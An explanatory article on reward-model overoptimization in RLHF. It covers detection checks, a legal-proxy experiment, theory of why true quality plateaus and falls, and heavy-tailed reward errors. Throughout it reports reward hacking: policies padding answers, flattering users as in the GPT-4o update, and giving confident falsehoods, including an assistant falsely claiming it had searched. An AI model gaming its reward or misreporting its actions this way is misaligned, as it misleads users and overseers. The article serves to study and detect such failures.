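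Batch size matters because each update is estimated from a sample of answers. A larger batch averages out more of the noise, so more of each update goes toward raising the proxy reward. Developers also differ in how many updates they make from each round of answers. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so its 400 steps used only 25 rounds of fresh answers. If Rufus-Air's iterations are also rounds of fresh answers, its 29 iterations should be compared with DeepSeek's 25 rounds rather than its 400 steps.

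A KL penalty slows the policy's movement and can eventually almost stop it, after which many more steps have little effect. Gao and colleagues found that PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's divergence from its starting point. The effect of a KL penalty depends on its reference policy as well as its strength. DeepSeek used a weak coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. Each replacement resets the measured divergence to zero, so the penalty does not hold the policy near its starting point.

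The number of steps also depends on the size of the policy. In one set of experiments, the 6-billion-parameter policy had moved less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one after the same number of steps. Counting answers instead of steps doesn't give a consistent threshold either. The scores in the split-data experiment stayed together for about 150,000 samples, while the policy in the legal experiment lost accuracy within 1,440 answers. The proxy in the legal experiment did not measure correctness, so optimizing for it could bring little true improvement before accuracy fell.

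### Checking with a second reward model

Since step counts are a poor guide, trainers need a measure of quality other than the proxy reward. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) lists as a limitation that the reward score could not reliably predict performance during training. Scoring answers to held-out prompts with the reward model used in training, as Rufus-Air's developers also did, does not solve this problem, because overoptimization raises that score too.

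A second reward model trained on different comparisons is a better check. It takes little compute to run at every checkpoint, and it can detect errors specific to the first model's training comparisons. When the two models' scores diverge, the policy is probably exploiting the first model. However, splitting the data leaves each model with half as many comparisons.

The main weakness of this check is that both reward models can make the same mistake. In tests by Bai and colleagues, reward models strongly preferred a false answer about US presidential elections to one in which the assistant said it did not know and suggested a web search. In the false answer, the assistant claimed to have searched, then gave a fluent account with the wrong number of electors. If both models learn this preference from their halves of the dataset, their scores can rise together while honesty declines. Agreement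 between the scores is therefore much weaker evidence that training is going well than disagreement is that something is wrong.

### Asking people

The most direct check is to have people compare saved checkpoints. Bai and colleagues describe this as the rigorous method. Crowdworkers compare the policy at several points in training, including the start, and the researchers check the resulting ratings against the reward model's scores. This is slow and expensive, and trainers who can afford to compare only a few checkpoints may miss a short peak in quality.

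Human judges can also share the reward model's blind spots, especially when they resemble the people who supplied its training data. In the Anthropic project, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, so the choice of judges could change where quality appears to peak.

User comparisons can miss problems like those in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users and endorse nearly anything they said. In Lambert's account of the company's postmortem, offline benchmarks looked good and users preferred the new model in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic. Expert testers said that it "felt off," but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery. The company released the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. Flattery can be pleasant in a single conversation, so a comparison based on immediate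 preference may favor it.

### Watching task benchmarks

Benchmarks with known answers are easy to run and repeat, and their scores don't depend on anyone's taste. DeepSeek's experiments used them to detect the damage to coding. In early experiments for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), including mathematics prompts in the preference-reward stage lowered the score on AIME25, a mathematics competition, by 2%. The developers removed those prompts and left mathematics to a later stage with automatic checks. They also found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

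A falling benchmark score shows that something has gone wrong, but not necessarily that the reward model has saturated on its intended task. A policy can lose mathematical skill while its conversation continues to improve. Assuming that stable scores rule out saturation is probably more dangerous, because trainers can learn little about flattery, empty prose or excessive refusals from mathematics and coding benchmarks.

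Automatic scores for open-ended work can also become less reliable guides to human preference as the policy improves. In the summarization study, ROUGE, which counts word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained by imitation. On summaries from the policy trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level, so ROUGE would have been almost useless to a trainer for judging which of that policy's summaries people preferred.

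### The legal example, step by step

Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. Their proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, and took no account of whether the answer was right. Because the questions had known answers, the researchers could measure accuracy separately. They reported three early checkpoints from the 476-step run:

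| Step | KL divergence as logged | Proxy reward | Accuracy | Correct out of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 0.500 | 42 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 0.440 | 37 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 0.333 | 28 |

With only 84 test items, each accuracy has a margin of error of 10 or 11 percentage points. The drop from 42 to 37 correct answers could easily be chance. The drop from 42 to 28 is more convincing, because a difference that large would occur about 3% of the time if accuracy had not changed, treating the two tests as independent. At step 30, a trainer would have had good reason to test more questions but little evidence of a decline. The proxy reward hardly changed between steps 15 and 30 and then rose, so it gave no warning.

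The divergence grew nearly eightfold while the number of steps tripled, close to the ninefold growth that the quadratic rule predicts. But it only doubled between steps 15 and 30, when the rule predicts a fourfold rise. The logged values are also much smaller than the tens of nats reported in other studies. Training software often reports the average per token (a word or piece of a word). If these values are per-token averages, 0.00725 amounts to about 1 nat for a 140-token answer, so trainers should check the units before comparing runs.

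A larger test of 320 questions at the end of training confirmed the decline. Accuracy had fallen from 0.500 to 0.072, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted final answer had fallen from 90% to 11%. Many answers may have been cut off, since the prompt asked for the answer on the last line, responses could not exceed 256 tokens, and the proxy rewarded length beyond that limit. The drop in accuracy showed that the outputs had become less useful, but not whether the model had become worse at legal reasoning. The experiment used one random seed and a proxy much cruder than a learned reward model, so it is better as an illustration of detection than as a predictor of when other runs will fail.

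### Tracking the correlation between proxy and truth

The researchers also calculated a running correlation between the proxy reward and a true reward, using a moving window of 128 values. The true reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. A correlation near 1 would mean that answers with higher proxy rewards tended to be correct. In this run, the correlation stayed near zero and ended at −0.02.

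This check can reveal a useless proxy before average quality has changed much, but it is noisy. Even when the proxy and true reward are unrelated, 128 independent pairs will often give a correlation of at least 0.1 in either direction. The check is also less informative when nearly every response receives the same true reward, as happened here once most responses lacked an answer. The largest obstacle is that it requires the true reward for many outputs. Trainers must pay to have a sample labeled unless they already have the true reward for every prompt, in which case they could train on it directly.

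Sahoo and Shenk also tried to measure the divergence with the regret gap, the gain in proxy reward minus a scaled gain in true reward. They set the scale using the first 10% of training, about 47 steps, assuming the two rewards moved together during that time. But accuracy on the test items had already fallen to 0.333 by step 45. A detector calibrated on the start of a run can therefore include early damage in its baseline.

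Their third indicator failed more clearly. It measured how lawyerly a response looked, using the same three features as the proxy, and length dominated the score. As responses grew toward the token limit, nearly all scored close to the maximum, whether right or wrong. The researchers conclude that a diagnostic has to be structurally independent of the reward it monitors.

Other researchers have used an automatic reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained this way did better than one trained in a standard run with a KL penalty. GPT-4 was used both to judge the win rates and to identify which outputs counted as hacking, so the result depends heavily on how well it does both tasks.

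## Why does true quality level off while the proxy keeps rising?

True quality can level off for several reasons, and a trainer has to find the cause to choose a remedy. Reward models make random errors, so part of any gain in score is luck. They also learn from a limited number of comparisons, which can support only a limited improvement. If the reward model can't tell good answers from better ones, a better training algorithm won't help. A policy can also stop learning for reasons unrelated to errors in the reward, in which case collecting more comparisons won't help.

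### Selecting for noise

Suppose each answer's proxy reward is its true reward plus a random error, and the two are independent. The reward model gives the same answer the same wrong score every time, so scoring it again does not average the error away. The highest-scoring answers will usually be better than average, but they will also have lucky errors. When true rewards and errors are both normally distributed, a formula from Gao and colleagues gives the expected true reward of an answer with proxy reward s:

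expected true reward = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Here X is the true reward, Z is the error, and Var is the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Each reward is measured relative to its average.

If X and Z have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so every two points of proxy gain bring one point of true gain. The same result follows from symmetry, because if two independent quantities with the same distribution add up to 4, each has an expected value of 2.

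The gap therefore widens as selection gets stronger. If X and Z both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 16 answers has a proxy reward of about 2.5 on average and a true reward of about 1.25. For the best of 1,000, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3, so the true reward nearly doubles along with the gap.

More noise makes the line relating true quality to proxy reward shallower, but the line stays straight. If the errors have nine times the variance of the true rewards, true quality rises one point for every ten points of proxy gain. A trainer with few measurements could mistake this for a plateau, but the slope was just as shallow at the start. Noise of this kind can't make true quality rise steeply at first and then level off as the proxy reward keeps rising.

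The result holds well beyond normal distributions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors that are independent of true reward and light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. It proves that if true reward has no upper limit, the true reward of the best policy for the proxy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens toward zero. The next section covers heavy-tailed errors, which are an exception. A measure with a maximum, such as the share of correct answers, must eventually level off even with a perfect reward model.

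The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the reward model's errors are independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues write seems to fail in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates confident falsehoods makes its errors mainly on bad answers. Independent noise can still explain part of the gap between proxy and gold reward, but not the later bend in the gold curve. Gao and colleagues suggest measuring the noise's contribution as the difference between the slope of the proxy reward, which is roughly linear in the distance d, and the coefficient α in their laws for gold reward.

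### How much improvement the comparisons can support

One possible explanation is that the policy has used up the information in the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues analyze this in an idealized model with a large set of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from one normal distribution. A prompt makes each response a suitable candidate with probability p. The policy sees the results of M comparisons, made without knowledge of the prompt or the rewards, and then chooses a suitable response. Its average gain in true reward over the starting policy obeys

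gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward among the responses, and K is the KL budget, the largest average divergence from the starting policy that the trainer allows. The probability p measures how much the comparisons overlap from one prompt to another, and at p = 1 every comparison is relevant to every prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), a larger budget no longer raises the limit.

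The proof derives the two limits separately. The limit from K uses a standard inequality: the average of any quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the old average of e^f. Let f be t(R − μ), where R is the true reward of the chosen response, μ is the average reward and t is any positive number. The starting policy chooses without information about rewards, so the logarithm of the old average is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

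gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Since the rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one of those brings no gain on average. The policy can gain only from compared responses that suit the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. Let Z now be the largest gain available among them, or zero if none is better than average. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over these responses, and the average of that total is at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

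The table evaluates this ceiling for two values of p, with the KL budget at which it takes over.

| Comparisons | Ceiling at p = 1 | KL budget (nats) | Ceiling at p = 0.001 | KL budget (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 | 1.5σ | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 4.5σ | 9.9 | 2.5σ | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 4.9σ | 12.2 | 3.3σ | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4σ | 14.5 | 3.9σ | 7.6 |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 100,000 to a million raises the ceiling by only 9% at p = 1, but by 20% at p = 0.001. Extra data therefore raise the ceiling more when each comparison is relevant to few prompts.

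A real dataset may support much less than the ceiling. To show that the ceiling has roughly the right form, Aouad and colleagues choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair. With 100,000 comparisons, this fully ranks 447 responses. At p = 1, the best of the 447 is about 3.0σ above average, while the ceiling is 4.9σ.

The theorem explains why true quality levels off, but not why the proxy keeps rising. In the construction, the proxy gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons. Responses outside the comparisons all get the same score, so the proxy reward levels off along with the true reward. A neural network, by contrast, gives different scores even to responses unlike any in its training data. If those differences are unrelated to quality, the policy can keep raising the proxy reward without improving its responses.

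True quality can level off when the reward model cannot rank the best answers. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed under the initial policy, and the reward model ranks answers correctly except that it puts the best tenth in random order. Restricting the policy to that tenth requires a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3 nats, from the initial policy and raises the average true reward by about 1.75 standard deviations. Selecting for higher scores within that tenth raises the proxy reward further but leaves the average true reward unchanged.

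Theoretical work also finds that errors among high-scoring answers have the largest effect, because the best policy for a proxy weights answers exponentially by their scores. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes that overoptimization comes mainly from errors among the highest-quality outputs, and that a reward model only needs to rank those outputs accurately to guide reinforcement learning well. If so, the total number of comparisons can be misleading, because most may be between ordinary answers.

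### Testing the limit on comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of M with language models. Their gold model compared answers that a 4-billion-parameter model had written to 1,000 real user prompts, with 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies of three sizes on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. They did not train a policy. To imitate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, they reweighted the same answers by an exponential of the proxy score.

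The peak gain followed a + b√(log M), with a and b fitted to the data. R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, was between 0.97 and 0.99. With noise that changed about a third of the labels, R² was between 0.947 and 0.963. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse, with R² values of 0.57 and 0.80 for the smallest proxy.

This is good evidence that returns to more comparisons diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve in log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well as the formula did (0.990 against 0.992), and slightly better with noisy labels. Because a and b were fitted, the experiment did not test the height of the ceiling. Best-of-n with 8,192 samples also reaches only 8.0 nats, short of the 13.3 nats where the theory, at p = 1, puts the turning point for 300,000 comparisons.

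The experiment also doesn't show that the mechanism in the theorem is responsible. In the idealized model, a response outside the comparisons can bring no expected gain. The test prompts were all new, so the measured gains came from the proxies' ability to generalize, which the model leaves out. The researchers enlarged the dataset by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, so the benefit may have come from a greater variety of prompts as much as from more comparisons. True rewards were also not quite normally distributed. For the four prompts the researchers examined, the tail of low scores was longer than the tail of high ones.

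Twelve nats is not a suitable stopping point for reinforcement learning, because it uses KL divergence much less efficiently than the theorem allows. Wang and colleagues' policies were still close to their best after moving more than 100 nats.

### Rewards that barely differ

A policy can also stop improving under a reward model that ranks every answer correctly. If the policy's likely answers all receive nearly the same reward, the advantages PPO calculates are tiny and the policy hardly changes.

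*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relates training speed to reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers. It proves that the time needed for any given gain in reward, proxy or true, is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the starting variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. An accurate reward model can still have low variance, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores and not on how far apart they are. For example, a reward model could rank three answers perfectly with scores of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 and still improve the policy very slowly.

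Their main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with a strong existing reward model supplying the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by squeezing the true rewards closer together without changing their order. The sixth was therefore perfectly accurate, but its variance was only 0.11. The other five had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and correctly ranked 59 to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. The policy trained on the perfectly accurate proxy improved much more slowly in true reward than policies trained on the less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. Combining variance with accuracy raised it to 0.94.

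Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the same reward model can train one policy quickly and another slowly. Learning could also slow as training concentrates the policy on answers with similar scores, which lowers the variance. This extrapolates from the theorem, which concerns the variance at the start of training. GRPO partly offsets low variance by dividing by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences in score, but this doesn't help when the scores are identical.

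### Prompts whose answers all get the same reward

Identical scores are common with automatic checks, which often give only 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability q, the chance that all g answers in a group get the same reward is

q^g + (1 − q)^g

With g = 8, the probability that all samples in a group succeed or all fail is under 1% for a prompt the policy solves half the time, 43% for one it solves 90% of the time, and 85% at a success rate of 98% or 2%. When the success rate is below about 8% or above about 92%, most groups give the policy no learning signal. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives this probability and gives 85% as the share of groups without a learning signal at the worst point of training.

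The problem can grow during a run. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a GRPO run on mathematics problems, also with g = 8, in which the share of training steps with identical rewards rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, measured the share of groups whose answers all received the same reward in 245 training configurations. The share early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy, though some of that relationship probably comes from differences in model size and problem difficulty, which affect both. They also tested the effect more directly by adding artificial rewards to these groups, so that the real answers no longer all had an advantage of zero. Accuracy rose by 4 to 6 percentage points.

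A nonzero advantage does not guarantee useful learning, however. Yang and colleagues trained only on problems that the starting policy had solved eight times out of eight. Standard GRPO raised the average benchmark score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 35.8 to 38.7. When they replaced two answers in each group with deliberately wrong ones, the score reached 41.2, so the policy could still learn from these problems. But when they added only zeros to the reward calculation, without any wrong answers, the scores were 32.9 and 35.9, both below the 38.7 from standard GRPO. This seems to conflict with the benefit that He and colleagues found from artificial rewards. The difference may be that He and colleagues also applied their method to groups in which every answer was wrong, where lowering the probability of the sampled answers makes more sense.

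### Plateaus with reliable rewards

Training on automatic checks shows that a plateau can occur even when the reward is almost the same thing as the true objective. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems with known answers and measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems. As computing power C increased, the pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

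R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. With B = 2, close to the value for the paper's final recipe, a run has made 90% of its possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. The curve fitted to the first half of a run of 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) closely predicted the second half.

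The ceiling depended on how the policy was trained. In one experiment, the software that generated answers and the software that updated the policy calculated slightly different probabilities for the same words. Increasing numerical precision in the final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, with no change to the reward. Changing the loss function, enlarging the batch, allowing longer answers and using a larger model also raised the ceiling. So did leaving out prompts whose answers all got the same reward. Some of these choices mattered much less in the final recipe, where removing any one of them hardly changed the ceiling.

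In runs with small batches, scores on held-out problems from the training dataset kept rising while scores on other benchmarks stagnated. This pattern resembled reward-model saturation, and someone who saw it while training with a learned reward model might have blamed the reward model.

The S-curve is a useful summary, and Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical justification for it as an approximation in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. However, they find that how well fitted curves predict later performance depends on the training mixture and the benchmark. They also found that training reduced the average number of distinct approaches the policy used per question from 3.24 to 2.66 across 240 questions. A policy that tries fewer approaches has fewer chances to discover a better one, which could contribute to a plateau.

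Sampling more answers per prompt can sometimes restart progress. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had leveled off after 3,000 steps. With 16 answers per prompt, its mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 62.1 and then stopped rising. With 512, it reached 62.9 in slightly less time and 63.0 with more training. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts have a 15% chance of including a correct answer, and 512 attempts have a more than 99% chance. The gains were small, and they may not be due entirely to the number of answers, because the 512-answer run also used a higher learning rate and fewer prompts per step. Still, an exhausted reward can't have caused the plateau, because the same kind of reward produced further improvement.

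### Memorized training prompts

The training reward can also rise because the policy is memorizing its training problems, without improving much on others. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained several models on as few as eight problems with correct answers. In mathematics, the training reward first reached 99% of its maximum after 302 steps for a Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining, but after only 55 for a Llama model. When each reached that point, the Qwen model had gained 29.7 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of held-out problems, and the Llama model had gained 10.8. Further training added at most 1.5 points for Qwen and nothing for Llama.

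When the researchers replaced some of the correct answers with wrong ones, the Llama model's training reward rose about as high as before, even with 90% of the labels wrong, because the model was fitting whatever labels it received. This is ordinary overfitting, and scoring the policy on new prompts with the same reward will usually reveal it. If the reward rises on the training prompts but not on new ones, the trainer has no reason yet to blame the reward model.

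### Finding the cause of a plateau

True quality can level off for reasons other than errors in the reward model. The most informative way to find the cause is to train two copies of the same starting policy, one on the proxy reward and one on the true reward, with the same prompts, algorithm and compute. The reward model is the problem if true quality keeps rising only in the run on the true reward, while a plateau at about the same level in both runs has some other cause.

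Most trainers lack the resources to train a policy on the true reward. They can instead sample many answers from the policy whose quality has leveled off, select those with the highest proxy reward, and ask people to compare them with randomly chosen answers from the same policy. If people prefer the selected answers, the reward model still contains information that the policy has not learned. Hou and colleagues reported best-of-n gains, which are evidence of this kind. This comparison is uninformative if the policy's answers have become nearly identical.

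| Cause | Proxy reward on new prompts | True quality in a run on the true reward | Highest-scoring answers from the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Keeps rising | Rises faster than with the proxy | Better, but by less than their scores imply |
| Exhausted comparisons | Keeps rising | Keeps rising | No better than the rest |
| Policy has stopped learning | Levels off | Levels off | Better, if the answers still differ |

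More than one cause can operate in the same run, and a short run can make a proxy look like a better training signal than the true reward. Razin and colleagues trained copies of one policy on learned proxies and on the true reward. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned proxy raised true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, because the proxy's scores had a higher variance. With longer training, true reward leveled off sooner under the learned proxies and sometimes fell.

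## Why does true quality then fall?

True quality falls when reinforcement learning replaces good answers with worse ones that the reward model scores higher. A reward model is most likely to make such errors on answers unlike those in the comparisons it was trained on, and further reinforcement learning makes these answers more common. Independent, well-behaved noise in the reward model slows the growth of true quality but doesn't reverse it.

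### How a cue stops tracking quality

A reward model learns which features of an answer predict people's choices. Some of these features, such as a correct fact, are part of what makes the answer good. Others, such as length, only accompany quality. Thorough answers tend to be longer than careless ones, so a reward model can predict many choices by rewarding length itself.

Suppose the answers in the comparisons are 100 to 300 words long, and within that range each extra 100 words goes with one more point of quality. The reward model learns to add a point per 100 words. Past 300 words, the extra text is padding, and each 100 words of it takes away half a point. The reward model can't learn this, because none of its comparisons includes an answer that long. A policy that starts at an average of 200 words then goes through these stages:

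1. Longer answers score higher, so training makes them more probable. At 300 words, the proxy reward and true quality have both risen by one point.
2. The policy keeps lengthening its answers because the score keeps rising. At 500 words, the proxy reward is up three points, and true quality is back where it started.
3. At 700 words, the proxy reward is up five points, and true quality is one point below its starting level.

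The reward model applied the same rule throughout, but the policy moved to answers for which the rule was wrong. Such a change in a model's inputs is called distribution shift.

A low error rate on held-out comparisons gives limited protection against this. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees a good policy, but also that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions can still lead to a bad one. For example, suppose all answers are equally good, but the reward model overrates one in 1,000 by five points. Its average error is 0.005 points. With a KL penalty of strength 0.5, the best policy for this reward multiplies the odds of the overrated answers by e^10, or about 22,000. They then make up 96% of all answers, and the average error rises to 4.8 points.

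Researchers have observed this with several cues. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which a policy wrote longer, lower-quality answers after being trained with a reward model based on Stack Exchange votes. In the legal experiment described earlier, the proxy explicitly rewarded length, and most responses lacked a usable final answer by the end. Confident tone was the likely cue when Anthropic's reward models preferred a fluent false answer about elections to an admission of ignorance. For flattery, the same paper cites another 2023 study, in which a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed the same problem in a released product.

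Specialized vocabulary can also serve as a cue. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a production system that used a language model to judge explanations of defects. When a revised prompt adopted the judge's preferred wording, the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. In this example, quality stayed flat rather than falling, and the higher score came from editing a prompt rather than from reinforcement learning.

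### A worked example with five outputs

The same paper includes an example small enough to calculate exactly. A policy can produce only five outputs, labeled a to e. Output c is the best, but the proxy gives higher scores to d and e, which the starting policy rarely produces. The best policy under a KL penalty follows the same formula as before, rescaled so that the shares add up to 1:

new share ∝ starting share · e^(λ · proxy reward)

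The optimization pressure λ equals 1/β. The table follows the outputs as λ rises.

| Output | True reward | Proxy reward | Share at λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 6 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00 | 0.00 | 50% | 22% | 1% | 0% |
| b | 0.50 | 0.45 | 30% | 32% | 13% | 0% |
| c | 0.90 | 0.80 | 16% | 35% | 55% | 20% |
| d | 0.40 | 0.92 | 3.5% | 10% | 25% | 47% |
| e | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.5% | 2% | 6% | 33% |
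| Average true reward | | | 0.3085 | 0.513 | 0.666 | 0.398 |
| Average proxy reward | | | 0.300 | 0.527 | 0.785 | 0.923 |

Up to λ = 2, most of the improvement comes from replacing the worthless output a with c. Outputs d and e also become more common, but they are still rare, and both are better than a. By λ = 6, a has almost disappeared, c makes up more than half of the total, and true reward is near its peak of about 0.666. Between λ = 6 and λ = 20, d and e mostly replace c, and true reward falls to 0.398.

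An output gains share whenever its proxy reward is above the current average. Output c, which has the highest true quality, has a proxy reward of 0.80. It gains share until the average reaches 0.80, shortly after λ = 6, and then loses share as the average keeps rising.

A short calculation gives the general rule for when true reward turns. Differentiating the average true reward with respect to λ gives

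rate of change of true reward = covariance of true reward and proxy reward

where the covariance is taken over the policy's current outputs. True reward therefore rises while the two rewards are positively correlated among those outputs, and falls once the correlation is negative. In this example the correlation is 0.93 at the start, about zero at the peak and −0.99 at λ = 20. A trainer who validated the proxy on the starting policy's outputs would have found it excellent.

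At λ = 20 the policy is still better than it was at the start. With unlimited pressure it would produce only e, and its true reward would be 0.1, well below the starting level.

Errors on common outputs also matter. In another of the paper's examples, the proxy's largest error is on a, the most common output. True reward then falls from the beginning, because true and proxy rewards are already negatively correlated among the starting policy's outputs. True reward rises before it falls when the proxy tracks it well near the starting policy but poorly farther away.

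### Attributes missing from the proxy

Optimizing a proxy can lower true quality if the proxy leaves something out, even if it is accurate about everything it measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) represents the world as a list of attributes that a person values, and the proxy includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so increasing some attributes can require reducing others.

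Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose those two start at 1 while diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. At first, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by only a seventh as much, so the total rises. It peaks at 20, when all four equal 5. After that, each gain in revenue or engagement quality reduces diversity and well-being by more than the gain, so the total falls. If diversity and well-being fall to zero, the total is 14.1, lower than at the start, although the proxy has risen from 2 to 14.1.

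Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. Another theorem gives two conditions under which true utility eventually falls below any given level. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns are one way to meet the first condition.

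The theorems assume that the optimizer pushes the proxy to its limit, which a training run of a few hundred steps may not do. They also assume that attributes compete. A reward model that doesn't measure candor is dangerous if flattery raises the score, because a policy can't easily be both flattering and candid. Leaving out an attribute that doesn't conflict with the measured ones should do much less harm.

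### When useful behavior runs out first

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the decline geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They study Markov decision processes, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action and moves to a new state with fixed probabilities. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The policy's average total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward.

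Each policy can be represented as a point in space, and each reward function as a direction. Policies farther along a direction earn more of that reward. When there are finitely many states and actions, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. If the angle between the proxy and true directions is less than 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy direction raises both rewards. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can't continue straight. It then moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true reward.

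A two-dimensional example shows how true reward can rise and then fall. Let x be how often a policy checks its facts, up to a maximum of 1, and y how often it sounds certain, up to a maximum of 3. The proxy reward is x + y and the true reward is x − y/2, so their gradients are about 72 degrees apart. From x = y = 0, the proxy rises fastest when x and y increase equally. When both reach 1, the proxy reward is 2 and the true reward is 0.5. After that, x is at its maximum and only y can grow. When y reaches 3, the proxy reward is 4 and the true reward is −0.5.

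This proxy overvalues certainty by the same amount everywhere, so the decline was not caused by a reward model extrapolating badly. True reward fell because the policy exhausted the useful ways to raise the proxy score while harmful ones remained. Scoring unfamiliar answers more accurately would therefore not prevent every decline.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such declines are in small simulated environments, including grids and branching trees, with randomly drawn rewards and proxies at various distances from them. True reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. Declines were less common when the angle between proxy and true reward was small. This percentage depends on the mix of environments and proxies, so it is not an estimate for language models, but it shows that an imperfect proxy often causes no decline. The geometric explanation assumes that training roughly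 follows the steepest path, which is harder to check for a large neural network.

### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa and colleagues examine what happens when a reward model is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, for every t > 0,

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

"Catastrophic Goodhart" (Kwa et al., 2024) proves that if the starting policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, some policy has both an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, meaning that its output distribution has hardly changed.

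In the proof, the policy produces extreme rewards slightly more often than the original model does. Suppose the original model's probability of a reward above x is 1/x², so rewards above 10,000 occur once in 100 million answers. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 answers gains at least 10 points on average, with a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.01 nats. Producing rewards above a million once in 100,000 answers also adds at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. If the probability were instead e^(−x), a light tail, gaining 10 points this way would require a KL divergence of close to 10 nats, however extreme the rewards were.

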